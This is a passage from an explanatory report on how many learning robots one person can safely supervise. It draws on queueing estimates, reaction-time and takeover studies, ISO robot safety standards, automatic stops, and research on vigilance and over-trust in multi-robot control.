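*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) gives an estimate of this kind for learning robots. A robot arm learns hard tasks, such as fitting a disk onto a rod, with the help of an easy opposite task, such as taking the disk off. The policies for the two tasks alternate and reset the scene for each other, like those of Telrandhe and Sharma. If the easy policy fails to reset the scene, the arm returns to its home position and pauses until a person resets the scene. The resets worked in 80% to 95% of cycles, depending on the task.

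The team timed one robot and multiplied:

Utilisation = number of robots × intervention time ÷ rollout time

On the test-tube task, the robot spent 1,365 seconds on rollouts and its operator spent 42 seconds on recovery. Ten such robots would need 420 seconds of help in the same period, so the operator would be busy 30.8% of the time.

| Task | Rollout time | Intervention time | Utilisation with ten robots |
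|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |

*The single-robot timings of Qiao and colleagues, and their estimate for one shared operator.*

Qiao and colleagues say that nobody ran ten robots and that the averages put no bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The queue model gives a rough idea of both. If the test-tube robots failed as randomly as the robots in the worked example, the person would already be busy for about 27% of calls, at a utilisation of 31%. For the disk task, the person would be busy for about 8% of calls. The average wait would be short, around a third as long as one help for test tubes, and a paused arm loses only time while it waits. On workload alone, one person could plausibly supervise ten of these robots.

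On the disk task, a fifth of the automatic resets failed. If that rate applied to all 60 rollouts the robot made on its own, the 21 seconds of recovery would average about two seconds per failure. That is enough time to move a disk, but hardly enough to also notice a paused arm, walk over and check the scene. With ten robots spread over a room, noticing and walking would probably take more of the operator's time than the recovery. This utilisation figure also leaves out time spent watching, so a supervisor who must watch the moving arms has less spare time than 69% suggests.

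Qiao and colleagues propose staggering the robots' periods of practice and training so that fewer need help at once, and queuing any remaining alerts. They have not measured how much this would help.

### Sharing robots between two people

Two people supervising ten robots have the same 1:5 ratio as one person supervising five, but the waiting times can differ. If each person looks after a separate group of five, each group works like the five-robot queue, so 35% of calls wait, the average wait over all calls is 28 seconds, and an average of 8.72 of the ten robots are running. If both people serve all ten, a robot waits only when both are busy.

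With two people, the only change to the calculation is that they restart two robots per minute when at least two have stopped. A newly stopped robot's wait depends on how many of the other nine have already stopped. If the time with none of the nine stopped counts as 1, the time with one stopped is 0.9, with two 0.36, with three 0.126 and with four 0.038, and the time with five or more is tiny. These add up to 2.435. The times with two or more stopped add up to 0.535, or 22% of the total, so 22% of calls wait. The average wait falls from 28 seconds to just under 10, and an average of 8.96 robots are running.

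Supervising the robots as a team helps when one person would otherwise stand idle beside five robots that need no help while a queue forms at the other table. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* likens this shared arrangement to a call centre. Aviation researchers call it m:N operations, in which a team of m remote pilots manages N aircraft together, and *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* applies queueing theory to it.

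When two people share ten robots, each knows any given robot less well than if they had five of their own. If that made each help take 15 seconds longer, the average wait would still be shorter than with separate groups, 18 seconds instead of 28. But the pair would keep an average of 8.65 robots running, slightly fewer than the 8.72 with separate groups.

The evidence from experiments is thin. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien gave each of 30 pairs of people 24 simulated rescue robots and let them choose how to organise themselves. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, twelve divided them up, and the rest mixed the two. The joint pairs found more victims than those who divided the robots, but they also let more victims pass through a camera's view unmarked. However, eight of the eleven joint pairs had robots that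 planned their own routes, against three of the twelve divided pairs. Pairs with such robots found more victims overall, so the comparison can't separate the effect of joint control from the effect of route planning.

Pairs can also divide the work by type, as the two people in *HELP* do. In their bomb-search experiment, Whetten and colleagues measured this specialisation as the difference between the two members' counts of active minesweeping robots. It correlated strongly (0.89) with the number of mines a pair found, but made no difference to the number of bombs. A pair that used hardly any minesweepers would score low on specialisation and also find few mines, so the correlation may partly reflect how many robots were working.

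### Choosing whom to help first

When several robots are waiting, the order in which the person helps them affects their total downtime. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by Mau and Dolan, gives the example of two robots that stop at the same moment, one needing 10 units of help and the other 5. The person works for 15 units in either order. If the person starts with the long job, the robots are down for 10 and 15 units, 25 in total. If the person starts with the short one, they are down for 5 and 15 units, 20 in total.

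The choice is harder when a second robot stops while the person is already helping the first. Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning. Switching reduces total downtime only if the new job is shorter than the first by more than twice the time between the two stops. If the person is 2 units into a 10-unit job when a 7-unit job appears, switching gives a total downtime of 26 units and finishing the first job gives 25.

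One simulation had 25 robots, each of which needed help once, at a random moment within a neglect time of 180 units, and counted how many the person could help before that time was up. With a mix of jobs averaging 5, 25 or 45 units, the person helped 6.6 robots when serving them in order of arrival and 11.1 when using the scheduling rule. Dividing the neglect time by the average job length predicts 7.2. When all jobs took about 15 units, the rule made little difference, with 11.6 robots against 10.9. Part of the rule's advantage comes from leaving the long jobs until last, so those robots may wait a very long time or not be helped before the cut-off.

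Both *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* and *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2007) find that the largest manageable team is never smaller than fan-out. This seems to conflict with a queue in which eleven robots already wait more than two minutes on average.

Both results occur because calls for help bunch together. This leaves the supervisor of eleven robots idle 16% of the time, and extra robots fill some of those gaps. With fifteen robots, an average of 9.6 are running, more than with eleven. That average can approach 10 but never exceed it, because ten running robots produce one stop per minute and the person can restart only one robot per minute. Queueing therefore doesn't prevent a team from growing past its fan-out, provided that each robot can wait more than four minutes for help. A maximum team size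 gives little indication of how long robots will wait.

In the worked queue, every order gives the same average wait unless the person can tell in advance which robots will be quick to help. Often they can, since a fallen cup obviously takes less time to fix than a jammed gripper. Software that tries to plan ahead can make waits longer. One version of the program that Cummings and Mitchell tested highlighted periods when several drones would need attention together and suggested changes to the timetable. Its users fixated on perfecting the timetable and missed problems that had already happened. In the busier session, they had significantly more queueing than users of the most automated version, which offered no such suggestions.

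Mau and Dolan also treat all jobs as equally important. Doing the quickest job first makes sense when a delay only reduces running time. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, consider systems where late attention to a high-priority task can be catastrophic. In such a system, it would be a mistake to follow the shortest-first rule and clear three quick resets before turning to an arm that is pressing on something it shouldn't.

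## The time available to stop a harmful action

Even a supervisor who skips the quick resets and goes straight to the arm that is pressing on something may arrive too late. The time to harm runs from the first visible sign of a dangerous action to the damage or injury. A stopped robot that needs a reset can wait indefinitely and lose only data, but the supervisor has to stop a dangerous action within the time to harm.

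The supervisor's response time has four parts: noticing the sign, waiting until they are free, working out what is happening, and acting. The robot then needs a moment to come to rest. An intervention prevents the harm only if:

Noticing + waiting + working out + acting + robot's stopping time < time to harm

The earlier formulas counted noticing as part of waiting time. Separating the two helps here because a person can abandon a reset halfway through but can't react to something they haven't seen. Adding robots mainly lengthens noticing and waiting, so the supervision ratio matters only if the other parts of the response leave time to spare.

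An arm moving at 0.5 m/s towards a glass 20 cm away hits it in 0.4 seconds. A gripper squeezing a full plastic bottle, with its jaws closing at 0.5 cm/s, bursts the cap off after another 4 cm, or 8 seconds. A mobile robot drifting at 0.1 m/s towards a walkway 3 metres away reaches it in 30 seconds.

### How long people take to respond

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response into perceiving the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving a hand to the stop button. Perception typically takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. For the hand they use Fitts' law, a formula from psychology:

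Hand movement time = I × log₂(D ÷ S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. If the button is ten times as far away as it is wide, the hand needs 0.24 to 0.41 seconds to reach it, which could use up all the time available to save the glass.

In one experiment, nine men watched an arm move back and forth and pressed a button whenever it went past its target, which it did three times in every 20 to 30 movements. The arm overran by an average of 10.9 cm at 45 cm/s and 6 cm at 15 cm/s. These distances correspond to reaction times of about 0.25 seconds at the faster speed and 0.4 seconds at the slower one.

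At 0.5 m/s, the same men might have stopped the arm after about 12 cm and saved the glass. But they had practised, had only one robot to watch and knew exactly where it should stop. A learning robot has no fixed path, and its reach towards a glass can look the same whether it is about to grasp the glass or knock it over. Helander and colleagues also cite a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto, in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, during which an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels more than 26 cm.

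The robot's stopping time shortens the deadline. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses 0.4 seconds as the reference time for an arm to stop after its power is cut. If the arm brakes evenly over that time, it travels another 10 cm, so the person would have to press the button within 0.2 seconds. Even the men who were expecting an overrun weren't that fast. In practice, nobody can save the glass, even when supervising only one robot.

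A person can press a stop button very quickly if it is already in their hand. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed twelve men from the moment they let go of a touch pad until they pressed a stop button on the same hand-held controller. They took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. These times don't include noticing the fault and deciding to stop. A supervisor who has to walk four metres to a button on the wall needs about three seconds more.

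Noticing a harmful action depends on where the person is looking and what else they are doing. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) found that a robot travelled further before people stopped it if they were also doing a demanding task, if the movement started at the edge of their vision, or if the light was poor. Most of these conditions are normal for someone correcting one robot while four others move nearby.

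People may also hesitate after noticing a problem. Helander and colleagues point out that an injury can result from responding late or from mistakenly deciding that nothing is wrong. They describe a threshold for deciding to act that depends on the costs of each kind of mistake, and warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" may lead people to set it too high. Supervisors in robot learning have a similar reason to wait, because stopping early produces poor data.

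*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dancer performing with a robot arm while a colleague watched intently with her hand over a stop button. She pressed it only when the end of the arm came close to the dancer's thigh. Afterwards, she said she had been unsure whether she had pressed it properly, and had worried about interrupting someone who was enjoying the dance. She was supervising one robot and had no other task, although this is only one incident.

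People watching a single robot sometimes see a mistake coming. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people began to react visibly an average of 0.02 seconds before the moment the researchers had marked as the start of an error. But the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so a supervisor can't rely on the average.

### What the driving studies measured

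Research on partly automated cars offers far more data on how long people take to regain control. These cars ask the driver to take over, so the driver doesn't have to notice the problem unaided. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the time from this request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. It reports a meta-analysis of 520 cases with an average of 2.72 seconds. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Among cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so times from simulators may not carry over to real vehicles.

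People take longer to understand a busier scene. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take very long, so a deadline based on the average would be too short for the slow ones. People also tend to overreact when they have very little time. But much earlier warnings aren't always better, because people may mistake them for false alarms.

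These drivers sat in the vehicle and had only that vehicle to supervise. A supervisor who turns to a robot across the room has to find it, work out what it was trying to do and perhaps pick up a controller. For the bottle and the walkway, 5 seconds is a reasonable guess for the response time once the person is free, but it could easily be longer.

Remote driving gives a much larger figure of 161 seconds, the average length of an operator's intervention. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites it from *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003). It measures how long the operator is occupied, not how quickly they react. If an operator needed 161 seconds for each of four cars in turn, the last car would go unwatched for over 8 minutes. During one intervention of that length, the drifting robot would travel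 16 metres.

### How the ratio affects each hazard

The queue in the previous section gives a rough idea of how often a busy supervisor would be too late. Suppose the supervisor always finishes helping the current robot, and any others already in the queue, before looking up, and then needs 5 seconds to notice, understand and act. That leaves 3 seconds of waiting in the bottle case and 25 in the walkway case.

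| Hazard | Time to harm | Too late at 1:1 | Too late at 1:5 | Too late at 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits glass | 0.4 s | Nearly always | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Gripper bursts bottle | 8 s | Rarely | 34% | 71% |
| Robot enters walkway | 30 s | Rarely | 26% | 63% |

*Robots run for 10 minutes and need 1 minute of help, both on average. The 1:1 column assumes that the person is watching.*

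A real supervisor would do better by glancing up. If they checked the room every ten seconds while helping a robot, and dropped their work when they saw trouble, they would always catch the robot before it reached the walkway. They would still lose about a quarter of the bottles at 1:5 and half at 1:10. This assumes a glance is enough to spot the problem, which is optimistic for a gripper slowly squeezing something at the far end of a row.

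Stopping the mobile robot on the walkway ends the danger for as long as it stands still. But stopping the gripper leaves it pressing on the bottle, and stopping an arm that is tilting a jug leaves the jug pouring. In those cases the person has to both stop the robot and correct it before the deadline.

### Protection that doesn't rely on the supervisor

A slower robot leaves more time to stop it before it does harm. In the 1980s, American and international standards required robots to have a slow mode of at most 25 cm/s, at which the arm would take 0.8 seconds to reach the glass. Helander and colleagues call this limit "clearly arbitrary". The Japanese limit of 14 cm/s came from Sugimoto's experiment. The average reaction time plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds, during which an arm at 14 cm/s moves just under 20 cm. Someone programming the arm would probably keep their face 20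 to 30 cm away to see clearly, so nearly everyone could stop it in time. Beauchamp used the same viewing distance and recommended 17 cm/s.

Those limits protect one person who is programming one arm and paying attention to it. They would give less protection to someone supervising five arms. Slowing the robots to 14 cm/s would also mean collecting far fewer rollouts an hour.

An automatic stop is triggered by the robot's own sensors or limits, without a person. Some respond to contact. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested a touch-sensitive covering that makes an arm react to a collision. The slowest reaction took 0.29 seconds, but the slow reactions came with gentle contacts. In reactions longer than 0.2 seconds, the estimated force averaged 60 newtons, compared with a limit of 280. Such a system limits the injury from a collision but doesn't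 prevent the collision.

Other automatic stops act before contact. The system in *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* uses cameras to stop an arm when somebody enters a high-risk zone. It commands the arm to hold its position, which is faster than cutting the power. The average stopping times were below the 0.086 seconds that the paper calculated for the worst-case collision. That is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time, because an average over 20 entries to the zone is weak evidence of how long the slowest stop could take. The timing also began when the system sent the stop signal, so it left out the time the cameras needed to detect the person.

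An emergency-stop button does nothing until a person presses it, so the delay includes the supervisor's whole response time. With several robots, a single button that stops them all spares the supervisor from working out which one is in trouble, but it ruins every rollout in progress. Separate buttons save the other rollouts but add a chance of pressing the wrong one.

A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, so the time to harm no longer matters for anyone outside it. The fence does not protect the glass or the bottle, and people who reset scenes by hand have to go inside. Collins reports that relatively few injuries happened during normal robot operation, and that the greatest risk came from programming, maintenance or adjustment within the arm's range. Putting a cup back on the table also brings a person within that range, so a fence around a learning robot needs a gate that stops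 the arm when opened and keeps it stopped until the person has left.

### The industrial standards and the separation distance

ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), is the current international standard for installing industrial robots. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself. The 2025 edition of Part 2 incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The safeguards in Part 2 include stopping the robot while a person is present, letting the person guide it by hand, keeping a minimum distance between them, and limiting the robot's power and force.

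ISO distinguishes normal stops from emergency stops, which a person triggers, and protective stops, which safety devices can trigger automatically. It requires a risk assessment for each installation, because the same robot can be harmless carrying paper tissues and dangerous carrying a hot bolt. For the same reason, it avoids the term "collaborative robot" and calls only particular uses of a robot "collaborative".

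For keeping a distance, ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* quotes as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sp is the smallest safe distance between person and robot at a given moment. Sh is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C allows for how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

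Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.5 m/s. The sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 80 cm in that half second, and the arm covers 5 cm before braking and 10 cm while braking. With another 20 cm for the other three terms, the safe distance is 1.15 metres, most of which comes from the person's movement.

By the same calculation, a supervisor is a poor substitute for the sensor. If the supervisor reacts in 1.42 seconds, the distance needed rises to 3.9 metres. If they take 10 seconds because they are helping another robot, it rises to nearly 22 metres, which is more than most laboratories have.

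Neither ISO/TS 15066 nor ISO 10218-2 sets a limit on robots per person. The closest topic in ISO 10218-2 is "span-of-control", meaning which machines a control or an emergency stop acts on. This is useful when several arms share a button, but it does not address how many robots a person can pay attention to. A project that follows the standard could still need to decide how many robots one person should watch.

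The standard also doesn't cover every robot that learns. It assumes an industrial workplace closed to the public, and it excludes service robots to which the public has access. It excludes the driving of robots mounted on mobile platforms too, so it doesn't cover the hazard of the robot drifting towards the walkway, even if it covers the arm on top.

### What automatic stops miss

For the fastest hazards, good automatic stops make the supervision ratio largely irrelevant. A sensor that stops an arm before it hits someone works equally well whether one person supervises one robot or twenty. Only a machine can prevent these collisions, so a second supervisor would add almost nothing, and hiring more people for this purpose would be a mistake.

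But automatic stops react to what their sensors measure, usually contact, force, speed or position. A robot that picks up the wrong object can stay within the limits on all of these. For example, it might put a bottle of cleaning fluid on a lunch tray while moving slowly and gripping gently, and its force readings would look the same as in a correct rollout. Force limits designed to protect people can also be far too high to protect objects. The plastic bottle would burst long before the gripper reached 280 newtons, roughly the weight of 28 kg.

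This problem arose in *AutoRT* because its robots proposed their own tasks. A language model screened the proposals against written rules, including a ban on handling sharp or electrical objects. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a small percentage of unsafe tasks would pass the screening, making some human supervision necessary. They also paused a robot when the force on its joints passed a threshold, put an emergency-stop button on every robot, and required a person to keep all robots in sight unless the robots' workspace was barricaded.

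The researchers also removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle from the rooms beforehand. This is an easy way to keep a robot from picking up a dangerous object by mistake, since it can't put cleaning fluid on a tray if there isn't any in the room. The remaining mistakes are less harmful, so the supervisor needs to catch fewer of them in time. Removing dangerous objects doesn't help when the task requires them.

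Automatic stops can also add to the supervisor's workload. Someone has to find out why a robot stopped, and the standard requires measures to prevent unexpected restarts. A very sensitive system stops robots more often, and while the supervisor is checking one, they aren't watching the others for mistakes that sensors can't detect.

### Stopping, correcting and safe pausing

An operator can stop a robot in a fraction of a second but may need minutes to correct it. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a remote operator guided a self-driving vehicle past a construction site it couldn't get through alone. The emergency-stop command took effect after about 0.07 seconds, although the vehicle still had to brake. Getting past the site took 51 seconds on average with the faster of two control methods, not counting route planning.

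One person can supervise many more robots if each robot can stop itself in a safe state, because only the stop has to happen before the harm does, and the correction can wait until the supervisor is free. If a robot can't stop itself, the supervisor has to respond as soon as trouble starts and can't be busy with another robot.

Self-driving vehicles are designed this way. According to *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, the vehicle notifies a remote operator while it manoeuvres to reduce its risk. The operator typically takes over once the vehicle has reached a low-risk state, probably a standstill, and can then spend a minute understanding the scene without putting the vehicle in more danger.

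Nickerson and Skiena consider cars that need a remote operator to drive them through roundabouts. If the cars must keep moving, the planner has to space them so that two are never in roundabouts at once. If traffic can change that spacing, the safe plan is to send one car at a time, so the operator supervises only one. If the cars can pull over, each one waits outside the roundabout until the operator is free.

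Other simulations covered cars that couldn't wait for a remote driver. When 30% of the route needed a driver, the fan-out formula predicted 3.3 cars per person. With the cars spaced to avoid needing the driver at the same time, the simulations achieved the equivalent of 2.8 cars per person on different routes and 2.3 on a shared route. When 70% of the route needed a driver, the figure for a shared route fell to 1.1. These simulations assumed that the trouble spots were known in advance, but nobody knows in advance when a learning robot will fail.

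A pause is safe only if the robot can hold it without causing further harm. The arms that Qiao and colleagues used could wait in their home position for hours, but an arm that loses power might drop what it is holding, and a mobile robot that stops across a fire exit creates a new hazard. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe pause for each task, and sometimes for each stage. An arm carrying a full jug should set the jug upright on the table before it stops. This takes time and requires the policy or a backup program to still be working.

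## How well people watch several robots at once

Automatic stops leave the supervisor with the mistakes that sensors don't register, such as an arm gently putting cleaning fluid on a lunch tray. To catch one of these, the supervisor has to look at the right robot at the right moment and understand what it is doing. Researchers have mostly tested how well people do this by giving them simulated vehicles and adding more until their performance got worse.

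### Four, eight and twelve robots

Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, had people search a simulated disaster site with four, eight or twelve robots. Performance improved from four robots to eight and fell from eight to twelve. With each increase in team size, workload rose and each robot contributed less. They considered this consistent with a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. But with only three team sizes tested, the true peak could lie anywhere from five to eleven robots. In the experiment by Crandall and Cummings, where each lost robot took a point off the score, people did best with four to six.

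Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, split the job into steering robots into new areas (exploring) and looking for victims in the camera images (searching). People who did both again performed best with eight robots. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) compared the same jobs in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*. With twelve robots, people who did both explored about as much ground as people who only explored, but found only half as many victims as people who only searched.

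The paper concludes that navigation limits team size and is the best part of the job to automate. A supervisor of robot arms does resets and corrections instead of navigation, but watching probably suffers first there too, because an idle arm is easier to notice than a missed warning sign.

Automating navigation helps, but people still miss things. In the experiment where 30 pairs of people each shared 24 robots, Wang and colleagues gave half the pairs robots that planned their own routes. Those pairs found 15.9 victims on average, against 12.3 for pairs who had to set the routes themselves. But victims passed out of a camera's view unmarked about 70 times per session, compared with 43. The self-navigating robots hardly ever stopped, so there was more to miss, but they covered only 14% more ground while misses rose by 62%.

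Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, had people search for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots, using either live video or stored panoramic pictures. Both groups were equally good at finding victims, although those with live video marked the locations more accurately. Stored pictures work for this task because victims stay where they are, so the searcher can sometimes look later. They would not help a supervisor who has to stop a gripper before it crushes a bottle.

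### One commander and a hundred vehicles

People can direct much larger teams if they give orders to groups and let the robots navigate on their own. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on their work in OFFSET, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA. In November 2021, a team sent small drones and wheeled robots through a mock town at an army base. On the main days, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed between 81 and 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. The commander launched plans that the team had prepared beforehand and ordered groups to do things like inspect a building, and the vehicles found their own way.

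Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3%) exceeded the overload threshold. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with average values from a model of a different supervision task. The estimates are therefore least reliable for visual workload. The study also had only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system.

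Most of the overload came from giving orders by hand and dealing with faults. On the day official visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and the commander stepped in early to free those that were blocking each other. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the radio network kept failing. One commander described feeling "red lined" when only simulated drones were supposed to launch and the software couldn't be trusted to choose them. Picking a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew on the ground.

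One trained person can direct about a hundred vehicles, but this study is hard to use as evidence about preventing harm because other team members stood in the field as safety spotters. The commander worked indoors and couldn't see the vehicles. On the windy second day, some older drones began falling onto the town almost as soon as a mission started at 13:31. The commander's display wasn't receiving data from the vehicles, and the commander couldn't begin ordering those drones home until 13:37.

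### What spare capacity is worth

Outside these periods, the commanders had spare capacity. Whetten and colleagues argue that spare capacity can raise output, based on the simulation in which an operator who could manage ten robots did best with five.

In Whetten and colleagues' model, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator attends to it and falls steadily afterwards. Each robot needs a tenth of the operator's time, which gives the fan-out of ten. At full load, the operator has to leave a robot when its performance has risen from zero to only 10% of its maximum. Performance is back at zero by the next visit, so it averages 5%. With five robots, the operator can return before performance has fallen to zero, so each visit builds on the last. The advantage of running fewer robots remained when they varied the share of free time the operator spent on the robots from 10% to 90%.

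These settings favour leaving the operator spare capacity, because a fully loaded operator's robots do a twentieth of the work they could. But an arm that packs cups at full speed until it jams would gain little from an early visit. In the bomb-search experiment, people working in pairs got no more done per person than people working alone, though they felt 27% less time pressure in the harder version. Three quarters of those working alone thought they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful.

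For robot arms, the better reason to leave the supervisor spare capacity is that free time is their main chance to watch robots that haven't stopped. In the worked queue example, the supervisor is free 56% of the time with five robots and 21% with ten.

### Rare failures and trusted robots

Free time helps only if the person spends it watching, and people find that hard to keep up. The classic demonstration is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and were asked to respond to rare jumps of twice the usual length. Over two hours they missed more and more of them, and much of the decline came within the first half hour. In Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people monitoring a simulated self-driving car also detected fewer hazards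 as a 40-minute drive went on.

Supervising a learning robot becomes more like watching Mackworth's dial as the policy improves. Suppose each arm makes a dangerous movement once in 200 hours. A supervisor with five arms would see about one per working week, among some 3,000 rollouts. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had nothing else to do, the supervisor also handles resets and corrections. This work may help them stay awake, but it takes their eyes off the other arms. Busy people get tired too. The OFFSET commander's rating of their own fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 within two hours on the visitors' day, although that is one person on one stressful shift.

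Over-trust means relying on automation more than its reliability justifies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. People whose software had constant reliability missed more of its failures than people whose software alternated between more and less reliable. When monitoring was the only task, people were good at noticing the failures. So over-trust appeared when people had other work to do, as supervisors of several robots normally do.

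By that result, people might over-trust learning robots less than finished ones, because every policy update changes the robots' reliability. This would help most early in training, when failures are frequent and expectations are low. A policy that has worked well for two weeks is more worrying, especially if the next update makes it worse.

In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either drove it directly or set points for it to follow, which required less attention. In both cases, the robot sometimes got stuck. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stuck robot if it had been following points. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. The simulator could detect that the robot was stuck, but an arm that has picked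 up the wrong bottle may be unable to detect its mistake and raise an alarm.

The people in this experiment had been told to solve as many problems as possible, and the more independent robot let them do that, so they weren't necessarily being careless. Any project that gives its supervisor more robots because the policy has improved makes the same trade.

### Understanding a robot after switching

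Noticing that an arm is moving oddly is only the first part of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For an arm packing cups, that might mean seeing that the gripper is holding a cup by the rim, realising that the grip is slipping and expecting the cup to fall on the box below. A supervisor who has just spent a minute correcting another arm has to do all three again from a single glance.

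The experiment with 24 rescue robots gives a rough idea of how long it can take to understand a robot's situation. People using self-navigating robots took 31 seconds on average between selecting a robot and marking a victim, while people who had set the routes themselves took 19. In that time they had to stop the robot, find it on the map and work out where the victim was. Wang and colleagues suspect that the self-navigating group understood their robots' situation less well because they hadn't planned the routes. The times include the marking itself, so they overstate how long understanding takes. Even so, 19 seconds is more than twice as long as the gripper takes to burst the bottle.

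Sharing robots may make this worse. People who shared all 24 robots later deleted nearly half of the victim marks they had made, while people with their own 12 robots deleted about 16%. Some of the deleted marks may have been duplicates, since two people looking at the same pictures can mark the same victim twice. Still, the difference is a reason to hesitate before pooling robots between two supervisors, even though pooling shortens the queue.

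Changing the number of robots also affects how hard the work feels. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. Accuracy hardly changed when the number of drones differed by two from the previous clip, but people tended to rate the work as harder after a small decrease than when the number stayed the same, and as easier after a small increase. One participant called the drop a relief but said the change was "throwing me off".

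When the number of drones changed by eight at once, the lingering workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease. The effects were modest, and watching a short clip is very different from supervising robots in a laboratory for an afternoon. Still, the results favour adding arms one or two at a time. Hunt and colleagues also suggest making large changes on purpose, to clear the workload left over from a bigger team. That might make sense when taking robots away, but when adding them it would reduce accuracy just as the supervisor has more to watch.

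### When supervisors step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a robot-learning project, because its participants supervised a simulated arm while it learned. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each watched the arm on three tasks, for 24 runs in all. They had two camera views on a screen and could take over with a hand controller. To judge what the participants did, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task and used its estimate of how close the arm was to success at each moment.

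In the recordings, people tended to take over after the arm's progress had levelled off or reversed. The arm's actions were about equally good whether or not people stepped in, contrary to the assumption in earlier models of human supervisors that people react to a bad action as it happens. Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to write a rule that predicts an intervention when the arm has made too little progress over the last few steps. On recordings they hadn't used to tune it, the rule predicted 61% of the interventions, against 45% for a rule based on bad actions.

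The new rule also raised many false alarms, and only 17.5% of its predictions matched a real intervention. Stalled progress therefore predicts interventions better than the alternatives do, but it explains only part of what people respond to. The set-up may also have encouraged participants to respond to stalled progress, because they were there to intervene when they judged the arm unsuccessful or too slow. They had no reason to watch for danger, since a simulated arm can't hurt anyone.

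Their corrections were often imperfect. In 30% of the stretches where a person had control, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took over, and in 83% it made slower progress than the trained policy would have. The typical action during a correction led to a path about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long for ordinary demonstrations. This measure is a little harsh on people because it rewards speed, which penalises careful corrections, and it may undervalue sensible methods that the trained policy doesn't use. The person's action was better than the robot's at 52% to 70% of individual moments, depending on the participant.

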